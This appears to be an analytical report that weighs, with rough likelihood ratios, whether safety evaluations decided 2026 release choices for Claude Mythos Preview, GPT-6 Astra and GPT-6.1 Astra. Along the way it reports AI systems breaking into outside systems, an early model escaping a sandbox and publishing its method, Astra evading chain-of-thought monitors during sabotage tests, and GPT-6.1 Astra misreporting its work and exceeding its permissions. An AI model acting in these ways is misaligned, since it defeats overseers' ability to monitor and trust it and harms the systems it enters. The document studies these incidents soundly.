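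Officials can also keep evidence from disappearing. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*, fifteen state attorneys general have ordered OpenAI to preserve evidence about its agents' July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The order covers any notes the agents left for future versions of themselves. If a relevant file went missing after such an order, that would be much more suspicious than a gap in an ordinary archive.

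### What silence is worth

Investigators often find no memo. How much this matters depends on how likely a memo was to exist and how likely outsiders were to see it.

Suppose a memo crediting the test exists with probability 0.8 if testing was decisive and 0.2 if it was not. If the memo exists, outsiders see it with probability *d*. The chance that outsiders find no memo is then 1 − 0.8*d* if testing was decisive and 1 − 0.2*d* if it was not.

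| Chance that outsiders would see a memo | Silence if testing was decisive | Silence if it was not | Likelihood ratio | A 50% belief falls to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 48% |
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 40% |
| 90% | 0.28 | 0.82 | 0.34 | 25% |

Silence barely changes the odds that the tests were decisive if the company is secretive, but it cuts them by about two-thirds if the company publishes nearly everything or a court has opened its files. Even a complete archive would lower the likelihood ratio only to 0.25, because a fifth of decisive tests in this example leave no memo.

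A lack of complaints from former OpenAI staff before May 2024 is weak evidence that they had no concerns. Vox reported that month that OpenAI had told departing employees they could lose their vested equity if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. OpenAI then dropped the practice.

How much silence in the records proves also depends on how thoroughly they have been searched. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real outside systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search had missed some transcripts, which staff noticed in August while gathering files for METR. The missed transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January.

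Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. The absence of further known incidents was weak evidence in July, but this search makes it much stronger. The Next Web points out that almost no other developer publishes how many test runs it has searched, so a developer may have reported no incidents because it searched fewer runs.

### Publicised restraint and ignored warnings

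Developers have good reason to publicise restraint, because it makes them look responsible and their models look powerful, but little reason to report a warning that executives ignored. The calculation so far doesn't account for this, because it treats disclosure as equally likely whatever a memo contains.

Suppose forty evaluations across the industry produce alarming results. Executives restrict the model in twenty cases and launch it anyway in the other twenty. If the public learns of 60% of the restrictions but only 5% of the ignored warnings, it will hear of twelve restrictions and one ignored warning. Companies would then seem to act on 92% of alarming results, when the true figure is 50%.

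Silence should therefore count more heavily against some claims than others. If a test had led a company to restrict a model, the company would usually have announced it, so silence is fairly good evidence that this didn't happen. Silence is weaker evidence that no warning was ignored. Even if staff put 80% of ignored warnings in writing, outsiders who see 5% of those documents will find no record of a given warning 96% of the time.

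A public exchange in October 2026 between Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and a critic, Nathan Calvin, illustrates the bias. Amodei listed actions that had cost the company money, including its support for SB 53, its strict biology filters and the delay of Mythos. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, agrees they were costly, but thinks other legitimate considerations compelled Anthropic to take several of them, in ways the public could not easily see. Calvin's list included a weaker safety framework and large purchases of computing power. It did not include a launch that went ahead over testers' objections, but an outsider would be unlikely to know about one.

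Anthropic publishes some bad news about itself. In its August Risk Report, the company disclosed that it had directly trained a model on misaligned behaviour during a production training run, and that agents with access to sensitive resources had run unmonitored. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz credits the company for such disclosures, provided it has not silently left out anything worse.

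## Case: the restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model so far, and said in the same announcement that it would not sell the model to the public. The company judged the model too good at hacking and offered it only to organisations that maintain important software. According to Fortune (2026), this was the first time Anthropic had publicly called a model too risky to release. Critics soon suggested that Anthropic had actually restricted the model because it was short of computing power or wanted attention.

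| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 24 February | Anthropic's staff start using an early version, after a 24-hour review |
| March | The first outside partners get access; a data leak reveals that the model exists |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces the model and its partner programme, Project Glasswing |
| Late April | The White House opposes giving access to about 70 more companies |
| 2 June | Anthropic extends the programme to about 150 more organisations |
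| 9 June | Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with new safeguards, goes on general sale |
| 12 June | A US government order leads Anthropic to switch Fable 5 off for everyone; it later restores access |

The first partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations joined in April. Anthropic's terms limited them to using the model for cybersecurity work. Many partners had already been using it "for several weeks" by 7 April, according to the launch post quoted in the forum article *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*. Anthropic must therefore have chosen its first partners by about the middle of March. It could still have chosen a general release at any time before the announcement. The hypothesis that test findings caused the restriction therefore passes the hoop test on timing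 if executives had the findings by early April.

### What testing found

Anthropic reported three sets of hacking tests in the system card. On Cybench, a public set of hacking puzzles, Mythos Preview solved all 35 puzzles it tried, in all ten attempts at each. Anthropic now considers this benchmark too easy to be informative. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws in real open-source software from a short description, Mythos Preview succeeded on 83% of 1,507 tasks, compared with 67% for Claude Opus 4.6, the company's previous best model.

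The third test measured whether the model could exploit flaws that had already been found. Anthropic gave it crashes that Opus 4.6 had discovered in version 147 of the Firefox browser and asked it to turn them into attacks that could run any code. Opus 4.6 had managed this only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did it very reliably. Nearly all its successes used the same two bugs, so Anthropic repeated the test without them, and the model still did much better than its predecessors. The test left out some of the browser's defences, including the sandbox that isolates web pages from the rest of the computer, so these were not complete attacks on a Firefox user.

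Anthropic also tested the model on current software. With little human help, the model found flaws in major operating systems and web browsers that their maintainers didn't know about, and it often built working attacks that exploited them. It found thousands of these flaws, the oldest a 27-year-old bug in the operating system OpenBSD, according to DataNorth's *Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview with focus on cybersecurity*.

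Outside testers found much the same, with some limits. One group reported that an early version completed a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert more than ten hours. That simulation had no active defenders. The model failed a second simulation, based on industrial control systems, and found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reports that in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Mythos Preview solved 73% of expert-level hacking puzzles and was the first model to complete a 32-step simulated network attack.

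In June the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* The group concluded that Mythos's jump in exploiting software flaws was real and about seven months ahead of the trend, but that the practical gain in finding them was unclear.

The finding most likely to have influenced the decision is therefore that the model could build working attacks on unknown flaws by itself. A general release would have given every customer the means to create new attacks before anyone had fixed the flaws. A perfect score on puzzles that Anthropic already considered too easy and a 16-point gain on CyberGym are unlikely to have stopped a launch. Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, gave a similar account in an interview summarised in Podcast Digest's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*. He said the model's hacking ability had "spiked"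 relative to its other abilities, and that it found 250 flaws in an open-source codebase where the previous model had found 22.

Some findings about the model's behaviour were also alarming, but they probably didn't drive the restriction. When a tester told an earlier version to escape from a sandbox, it did so and then, without being asked, posted details of its method on obscure public websites. But Anthropic considered the final version its best-behaved model, and gave it to companies whose systems much of the internet depends on. A developer worried mainly about what the model might do on its own would probably not have given it to those companies first.

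Separating the evaluation from the ability it measured is harder. Anthropic's staff used the model for six weeks before the announcement, and some of them would probably have noticed what it could do even if the testers had run only the puzzles. The search for unknown flaws was also a capability evaluation, though much less formal than a benchmark, so "the findings" below include it. The formal benchmark scores alone were probably not decisive for anything.

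### A judgement rather than a threshold

In the system card's introduction, Anthropic wrote that it had withheld the model from general release "largely due to these capabilities", meaning the model's hacking skills. A few pages later, a footnote adds that the decision did not stem from the requirements of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy.

The footnote rules out the explanation that a formal threshold required Anthropic to restrict the release. The rest of the card supports the footnote, because nothing in Anthropic's risk assessment under the framework prevented a general release. The assessment covered four risks: known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, misaligned models, and the automation of research. It did not cover hacking. Anthropic concluded that catastrophic risk remained low overall, and that the risk from new biological weapons would stay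 low even if it put the model on general sale.

Anthropic also had little reason to invent the footnote. Crediting the framework would have made it look effective, and the company had adopted a new version only that February.

The footnote is still consistent with the weaker claim that the findings informed a judgement, and Anthropic wrote that it had made its decision "based on these findings". But the footnote means no written rule shows how good the model could have been at hacking and still have gone on sale. The word "largely" leaves room for other reasons, which Anthropic did not give in its account of the decision.

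### The disputed publication rule

If Anthropic "publicly" deployed a model significantly more capable than those in its last risk report, the framework did require it to publish a discussion of how the new model changed the report's analysis. Anthropic also had to publish one within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use posed significant risks beyond those of its public models. It published its discussion on 7 April.

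The forum article argues that this was probably too late under the first rule. The first partners had the model weeks earlier, and the article finds no principled reason to count access for about 40 more organisations as public deployment if access for the first dozen did not count. The article considers it unclear whether Anthropic broke the 30-day rule. Staff had used the model since 24 February, but the 30 days start when Anthropic determines that the added risk is significant, and the framework sets no deadline for that determination. Anthropic would have met the rule if it made the determination after 8 March, or if it never considered the added risk significant.

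The first complaint is reasonable, but it depends on whether Anthropic regarded the April release as public, a term the framework doesn't define. In ordinary language neither release was public, which would mean the company published its discussion before it had to. But Anthropic cites the rule in the system card as though it applied, which suggests the company did regard the release as public.

The author thinks the dispute matters little for catastrophic risk, except as a sign of whether Anthropic can follow its own checklist. The dispute also affects how much weight Anthropic's written rules deserve as evidence, because this rule was loose enough that outsiders can't tell whether the company followed it.

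### Capacity, cost and publicity

The main rival explanation is that Anthropic could not offer the model widely. The Financial Times reported that the company lacked the computing capacity and that the model was costly to serve, and OpenAI has argued the same.

The best evidence for this is an unpublished blog post that Anthropic accidentally leaked in March, which described the model as "very expensive" to serve. The Information reports that, according to the draft, Anthropic would have to make the model "much more efficient before any general release". The draft predates the public argument about Anthropic's motives, unlike the later denials.

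Other evidence is consistent with a shortage of computing power. The Information also reported that Anthropic's services had become less reliable as demand outgrew its servers. In May its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said growth had overwhelmed the company and increased its need for computing power, according to remarks quoted in Parekh's *AI*. Claude Fast's *Claude Mythos Preview* reports that partners paid $25 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $125 per million of output. That was five times the price of Claude Opus 4.8, the model Anthropic was selling to the public by June.

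Around the end of April, an Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "compute is not a constraint" (*Washington has a new Anthropic problem*), in response to a report about adding some 70 companies to the programme. The denial is weak evidence about whether Anthropic had the capacity for a general release, because it could have had plenty of servers for 70 more companies but far too few for all its customers.

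The partner programme is better evidence against the explanation that Anthropic restricted the release only because it was short of capacity. Anthropic gave participants $100 million in usage credits, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. At the partners' price, that would buy 800 billion output tokens. A company only trying to ration an expensive model would more likely have sold that capacity to any paying customer.

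The other rival explanation is that Anthropic restricted the release for publicity. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called Anthropic's approach "fear-based marketing". Fortune noted that the unusual decision could benefit a company reportedly preparing to go public, and compared it with OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 in 2019, when Amodei still worked there. The restriction surely attracted attention, but this doesn't show that Anthropic chose it for that reason. Altman runs a direct competitor, and OpenAI has itself given only vetted users unrestricted access to its hacking-capable models. The charge would also be more convincing if outside testers had found the model unremarkable.

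### Weighing the traces

The table tests the hypothesis that the findings were decisive for keeping Mythos Preview off general sale in April. If they were, Anthropic would have sold the model to everyone had it been no better at hacking than Opus 4.6. Under each of the first three rivals, a single other cause explains the restriction and the findings made no difference. Under the fourth, the findings would have been enough, but so would the shortage or the cost.

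The numbers are rough likelihood ratios, and those above 1 favour the hypothesis.

| Trace | Test | Shortage alone | Cost alone | Publicity alone | Either enough |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Access only for maintainers of important software, for cybersecurity work | Smoking gun that the findings shaped access | 5 | 5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| $100 million in credits | Straw in the wind | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
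| Outside tests confirm the hacking ability | Hoop | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 1 |
| Anthropic tries new safeguards on a weaker model first, as it said it would | Straw in the wind | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Anthropic's explanation and denials | Straw in the wind | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1 | 1 |
| Leaked draft makes efficiency a condition of general release | Smoking gun for cost, if the condition stood alone | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.4 |
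| Strained servers in spring | Hoop for a shortage | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Combined** | | **14** | **13** | **14** | **0.36** |

For the fourth trace, the programmer Willison quotes Anthropic's April statement that it would launch new safeguards with an upcoming Opus model, which posed less risk, and improve them there. Anthropic then released Opus 4.7, its first model with automatic blocks on dangerous hacking requests, according to Paath's *Claude Mythos Preview & Project Glasswing*. If Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview only because it lacked servers or wanted attention, it would have had less reason to do this.

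The evidence counts heavily against each single rival but slightly favours the view that either problem would have been enough. Starting from equal priors, the probability is about 25% that the findings were decisive and 69% that either problem would have been enough. The other three explanations get about 2% each.

The estimates depend heavily on the leaked draft. Anthropic may have written it after deciding to hold the model back on security grounds, in which case the draft only described another obstacle to a release the company had already decided against. An investigator who ignored the draft would put the chance that the findings were decisive at about 45%, and the chance that either problem alone would have been enough to prevent the release at 49%.

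Critics who cite the shortage can therefore reasonably doubt that Anthropic would have sold Mythos Preview to everyone in April even if the model had been harmless, but they have little evidence that the company's concern about hacking was a pretext.

The findings also affected who got the model. If the model had been harmless but too expensive to release widely, Anthropic would probably have offered it first to its biggest customers and let them use it for whatever they liked. It would have had no reason to choose the Linux Foundation, or to forbid partners from using it for ordinary work.

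### After the White House objected

In late April Anthropic wanted to expand the programme from about 50 organisations to about 120. The White House told the company that it disagreed, according to an unnamed official cited in a Bloomberg report relayed by The Next Web. The official gave two reasons. One was the risk of misuse, which had become more pressing because a small group of unauthorised users had gained access on the day of the announcement. The other was that Anthropic might not have enough computing power to serve 120 organisations without slowing the government's own use of the model. The National Security Agency was one of the model's users.

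This objection can't explain the first restriction, which Anthropic had announced about three weeks earlier. It might explain why the programme stayed small in May. On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations, more than twice as many as the White House had objected to. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) describes several weeks of close collaboration with the company's partners, the security industry and the US government before the expansion. The objection therefore probably delayed the expansion by about five weeks, although vetting that many organisations would also have taken time.

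The objection makes it harder to tell why Anthropic still hadn't released the model generally. Officials who opposed access for 70 selected companies would presumably have opposed selling the model to everyone. By May, Anthropic had at least three possible reasons to keep the model off general sale: its safeguards weren't ready, the model was expensive, and the government objected. Any of them might have been enough, so the fact that the restriction lasted through May is poor evidence of why Anthropic imposed it in April.

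The government's influence was much clearer on 12 June, three days after Fable 5 went on sale. At 5:21 that afternoon, Anthropic received an order to suspend access to Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic said the same day that it had to switch off both models for every customer to comply. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the same sequence. Neither a chip shortage nor a test by Anthropic would explain a shutdown within hours of the order. Anthropic said the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern, so the public record doesn't show whether someone else's test prompted the order.

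### Why Anthropic released Fable 5 in June

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it said that wider access would depend on building good enough safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*. On 9 June the company considered that condition met. Product manager Dianne Penn told Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, that the timing of Fable 5's release was "very much due to" confidence in the safeguards.

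The main safeguard is a new set of classifiers, which pass requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to the weaker Opus 4.8. Anthropic reported that in tests where nobody tried to evade the classifiers, they stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on hacking tasks. Outsiders then spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets past the safeguards on almost any request, and found none. The UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic released the model anyway, arguing that nobody can completely prevent such jailbreaks and that it aimed to make them slow and costly enough to catch.

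The price fell as well.

| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos Preview | $25 | $125 |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | $10 | $50 |
| Opus 4.8 | $5 | $25 |

Anthropic described Mythos 5 as comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger, so it was selling similar ability for 60% less. The lower price doesn't prove that the model cost less to run, since Anthropic may have set the April price high to limit demand. But it is what one would expect if Anthropic had made the model more efficient, as the leaked draft said it must.

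Capacity was still tight. Businesses that paid by usage got full access immediately, but Anthropic planned to include Fable 5 in subscriptions for only two weeks and to restore it later, when it had enough capacity. If a shortage of capacity was the only obstacle in April, it had eased by June but not disappeared.

Anthropic's large deals for computing power don't show how much its shortage had eased, because they pay for hardware over many years. The company had commitments of roughly $800 billion by October, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). To test the capacity explanation, an investigator would need to know how many more chips Anthropic was running on 9 June than on 7 April.

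The strongest evidence about June comes from comparing the two models Anthropic released that day. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model at the same price, but Anthropic offered the version with hacking safeguards to everyone and the version without them only to vetted partners. Neither cost nor capacity can explain that difference. Concern about hacking was clearly still determining who got which version, two months after the announcement had stopped being news.

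The safeguards also had commercial drawbacks. They sometimes blocked harmless work, and Anthropic began to keep business customers' data for 30 days to help detect attacks. Mowshowitz lists the data rule among the reasons for slower growth that summer. A company that had restricted its model only for publicity would have had no reason to accept these drawbacks once it decided to sell the model.

On 2 June, a week before the release, Anthropic wrote that general access would need highly robust safeguards that it and, as far as it knew, every other developer had "yet to develop". This fits the official account badly, because Anthropic is unlikely to have developed those safeguards in a week.

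The most likely explanation is that Anthropic relaxed its requirement for precision. In the same post, it wrote that safeguards had to be both strong and precise. It said the safeguards it released a week later were strong but stricter than ideal because it wanted to release Fable 5 as soon as it safely could. If so, the company accepted more false alarms rather than wait. That would be compatible with a sincere concern about hacking, but it would not explain why Anthropic was in a hurry.

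Anthropic's planned share sale is one possible reason. The company had confidentially filed to go public just over a week before the release, and The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model* linked the two in its headline. But the planned sale could explain either choice, since it gave Anthropic a reason to seem powerful and careful in April and to earn more money in June. Because this explanation fits both decisions equally well, neither gives it much support, although it may account for some of the timing.

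Better safeguards and lower costs therefore probably both contributed to the June release. The safeguards determined its form, because without them Anthropic would have limited the model to its partners. The lower cost may have helped determine the date.

### Verdict

| Claim | Judgement |
| --- | --- |
| A formal threshold forced the April restriction | Ruled out, unless the footnote is false |
| The findings determined who got Mythos Preview and for what | Very likely, about 90% |
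| The findings would have been enough to prevent a general release in April | Very likely, about 90% |
| Without the findings, Anthropic would have sold the model to everyone in April | Uncertain, between 25% and 45% |
| The findings alone kept the model off general sale through May | Unlikely, because the government had objected and the model was still expensive |
| Safeguards decided which version the public got in June | Nearly certain |

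The evaluation of Mythos Preview was very probably decisive, because it changed who got the model. It is much less clear that the public would have had the model in April without the evaluation.

The record most likely to change this verdict is a launch plan from February or early March, before the search for unknown flaws had produced much. Suppose the plan set an April date for general sale, with a price and enough servers to meet demand. If such a plan were twenty times as probable under the hypothesis as under its rivals, it would raise the hypothesis's probability from 25% to about 87%. If the plan instead limited the model to a few large customers until it became cheaper to run, it would show that the findings only changed which customers got access.

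## Cases: launches postponed or cancelled between August and November 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic publicly held models back three more times in the months after Claude Mythos Preview. In August OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra because the model might be too good at hacking. In September it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did badly on tests of whether it was honest and stayed within its permissions. In November Anthropic said it had postponed new models because its filters against misuse weren't good enough. Only GPT-6.1 Astra had a reported launch date when its developer changed plans, which makes it the easiest of the three cases to judge.

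### GPT-6 Astra

| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| July | OpenAI models escape from a hacking test and break into parts of Hugging Face, the AI hosting company |
| 6–7 August | OpenAI concludes that Astra may have "Critical" hacking ability, and announces a slowdown |
| 18 August | OpenAI says its largest planned training run is still on hold |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts that run |
| 1 September | OpenAI rates Astra Critical and judges its safeguards good enough for release |
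| 3 September | Selected organisations get Astra, with paying ChatGPT users and developers to follow within days |

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI explained that it could not rule out the Critical level, based on test results from the previous few days and expert assessments. An uncertain result was enough for OpenAI to act, as it had been for Anthropic with Claude Opus 4.

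Three more weeks of evidence removed the uncertainty. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks from known flaws. Astra might have seen some of those flaws in training, so OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. Astra still did much better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two undisclosed flaws. In a separate expert assessment, it built an attack that escaped a hardened browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer as soon as the browser opened a file.

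A Critical model needs safeguards during development as well as before release. OpenAI therefore concluded that it had to stop malicious users from building attacks with Astra, and to detect and contain Astra if the model attacked something on its own. Postponing the launch was not enough to deal with the second danger, because it existed inside the company too.

Most of the framework dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), so OpenAI did not write the rule with Astra's scores in mind. But the rule let OpenAI decide when the safeguards were strong enough, and the company was rewriting the framework in August 2026.

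#### What changed before release

In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but the tests compared two models rather than Astra before and after the August result. OpenAI had strengthened its hacking safeguards with every launch since February, so some of the gain would probably have come without that result.

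The same caution applies to Astra's behaviour. OpenAI gave both models very hard hacking tasks and a tempting chance to attack the surrounding infrastructure instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. OpenAI attributes the improvement partly to changes in pre-training, the first stage of training, and staff must have made those changes well before August.

Other changes are easier to connect to a cause, because OpenAI gave dates or reasons for them in August and September.

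| Change | Cause, by OpenAI's account |
| --- | --- |
| Pause on research runs in which frontier models could execute code or reach the internet | Hugging Face incident |
| Two-week pause in some training, including some of Astra's | Hugging Face incident |
| Monitoring whenever Astra uses tools, not only in training and tests | Astra's test results |
| Strictest security for all work with Astra | Astra's test results |
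| Advanced hacking abilities only for a small group of testers at first | Astra's test results |
| Automatic monitoring of customers' sessions for unauthorised actions | Both |

The extra monitoring of Astra is a good trace. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) ties the requirement to the preliminary finding of 7 August and applies it only to Astra. The monitoring also adds roughly 20% to the computing power that the monitored work uses. A company that only wanted to look careful could have chosen a measure that used less.

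The limit on hacking abilities is weaker evidence. OpenAI already gave only vetted users unrestricted access to its hacking-capable models, so it would probably have restricted Astra's most dangerous abilities even at the lower "High" rating. The Critical rating probably explains the extra stage with a small group of testers.

#### The Hugging Face incident as a rival

OpenAI says Astra took no part in the break-in. Fortune (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and an unnamed, unreleased model did, and that OpenAI has since deactivated the unnamed one. The incident could still have delayed Astra by changing how OpenAI trained and tested all its models.

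OpenAI was slowing down before it reached its conclusion about Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reports that earlier that week Michael Dalton, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, told a security conference that the company had started "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". A source quoted in Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* said the incident had started a broader shift in thinking at the AI companies. The two-week pause also covered some of Astra's training. If the released version depended on that training, the incident would have delayed the launch even if the evaluations had found no problem.

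The longer hold on OpenAI's largest training run is weaker evidence about the launch than it seems, because that run was for future versions of Astra. The company could release the current version whether or not the run had restarted.

OpenAI never published a planned launch date, which is the main obstacle to a firmer answer. Astra was still unreleased and under evaluation on 7 August and launched 27 days later, so the result can't have delayed it by much more than four weeks. The delay was about three weeks if OpenAI had planned to launch in mid-August, and there was none if it had planned to launch in early September. OpenAI wrote that it had delayed "parts of Astra's development and release", but outsiders can't check this without the original date. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration of its plans to delay the release. That suggests there was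 an earlier date, though the official may only have been repeating OpenAI's description.

Axios mentions other pressures. Several safety leaders had recently left OpenAI, and Andrew Freedman of the non-profit Fathom argued that more researchers would have left without a pause. OpenAI was also preparing for an expected share sale, and the government was setting up a voluntary review of new models. These pressures might explain why OpenAI publicised its caution or slowed research in general, but not why it added a monitoring rule for Astra alone after concluding that the model might be Critical.

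| Trace | Test | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI had the result four weeks before launch | Hoop | Passed |
| OpenAI added a monitoring rule for Astra once it had the preliminary finding | Smoking gun for an effect on safeguards | Passed |
| OpenAI abandoned an earlier launch date after the result | Smoking gun for an effect on timing | No such date is public |
| OpenAI was slowing down before the result | Straw in the wind on timing | Favours the incident |

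An unfavourable result did not always stop OpenAI from launching a model. Its monitors rely partly on the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before acting. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on launch day, reported that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling this text and less likely to include anything incriminating in it. When testers told Astra to carry out certain kinds of sabotage, it could sometimes evade the internal monitors. OpenAI called the trend serious but released the model anyway. It reasoned, perhaps soundly, that these results came mostly from tests in which it had instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol overall.

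The hacking evaluation was therefore very likely decisive for some of the safeguards around Astra. The chance that it changed the launch date is close to 50%, and OpenAI's launch schedule from July would probably show whether it did.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

The next case includes the date that is missing for GPT-6 Astra. On Monday 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was scrapping GPT-6.1 Astra. Zeff (2026) wrote in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the company had planned to launch it within days or weeks, aiming for a debut in October. OpenAI confirmed the decision that evening.

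Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the newspaper that the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was more deceptive, in that it wasn't always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also did worse on what OpenAI calls scope authorisation, pushing ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes using outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe. Both are measured by propensity evaluations, and Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, also reports that the model did worse on each.

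OpenAI could compare these with the results in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published less than four weeks earlier, which covers deception in coding, obeying restrictions and misbehaviour in realistic workplaces. No scores for GPT-6.1 Astra are public, and neither is the standard it failed. In *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, Beaumont (2026) quotes Jain as saying only that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

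The wording suggests a near miss. Beaumont reports that Jain also said the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. The fault may therefore have come with an improvement that customers would have wanted.

#### Politics, the training pause and product reasons

The news came at a convenient moment. AI executives were due to meet President Trump in Washington on 29 September, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was expected to attend. The week before, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that some of its agents had exceeded their instructions and accessed government websites without authorisation.

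| Rival explanation | In its favour | Against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI wanted to look responsible at the White House | The news came a day earlier | A short delay would have served as well, without publicising the model's faults |
| OpenAI had stopped launching models in general | It had just paused training | It sold the sibling model GPT-6.1 Sol |
| OpenAI was reacting to its agents' recent misconduct | The misconduct resembles one of the faults | It doesn't explain the emphasis on deception |
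| The model wasn't worth selling | GPT-6 Astra was new, and better models were coming | OpenAI had planned the launch, and the model was more capable than earlier ones |

The White House meeting explains the timing of the news better than the decision. OpenAI could have cancelled the model days earlier and waited to announce the cancellation. Jain gave the Journal an interview, so the company was not simply responding to a leak. But if it only wanted credit for caution, it could have announced extra testing. Instead it told customers that its newest model misled people about its work, and headlines such as Gangwar's (2026) *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* followed. The cancellation also came a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns*, 2026), when a company would normally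 prefer to have a new model to present.

A general slowdown fits the record poorly. Pausing training doesn't stop a company from selling a model it has already trained, and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and Luna only the week before. By mid-November it was also selling GPT-6.1 Sol; Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) lists that model's prices. Something specific to GPT-6.1 Astra must have kept it off the market.

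The pause may still explain why OpenAI cancelled the model instead of delaying it. The obvious remedy for a model that ignores its permissions is more training. If OpenAI couldn't do that during the pause, a fault that might otherwise have delayed the launch by a month could have made the version pointless. In that case, the test result would have stopped the October launch, and the pause would have turned a delay into a cancellation.

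The agents' misconduct could similarly have made executives less tolerant of a model that acted without permission. Perhaps they would have accepted the same scores in June. In that case both the scores and the misconduct were decisive, because the launch would have gone ahead if either had been absent.

Product reasons are the most serious rival explanation. OpenAI told the Journal it would concentrate on future models it expected to be even more capable. GPT-6.2 Astra came out only 50 days after the cancellation and, by OpenAI's figures, scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost. If executives already expected this in September, they had less to lose by skipping a version.

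Safety is also hard to separate from product quality here. An agent that gives a false account of its work is both dangerous and a bad product, so a manager who cared only about sales might have cancelled it because of the same test. The evaluation would still have been decisive, because the definition concerns the effect of the result rather than the motives of the people who acted on it. But a cancellation for that reason would be weak evidence about whether OpenAI would give up a profitable model for safety alone.

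#### Outside reactions and GPT-6.2 Astra

Outside experts mostly approved of the decision but could not check how OpenAI had made it. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of Oxford welcomed the decision and called for independent oversight, so that such choices don't depend on a company's voluntary process. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail, but said the published information did not show how likely the model was to cause harm. Denis Newman-Griffis of Sheffield wanted enforceable rules from governments and thought companies' talk of slowing down had changed little.

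Barez also warned that training a model to do better on the tests that revealed a problem does not necessarily fix the problem. This matters for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on 17 November. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section called "Blocker Deception", which the GPT-6 Astra card does not have. One would expect a new deception test if deception had stopped the previous version's launch, but this is only straw-in-the-wind evidence because OpenAI often adds tests to its cards. Scores for GPT-6, GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 Astra on the same two tests would be much better evidence.

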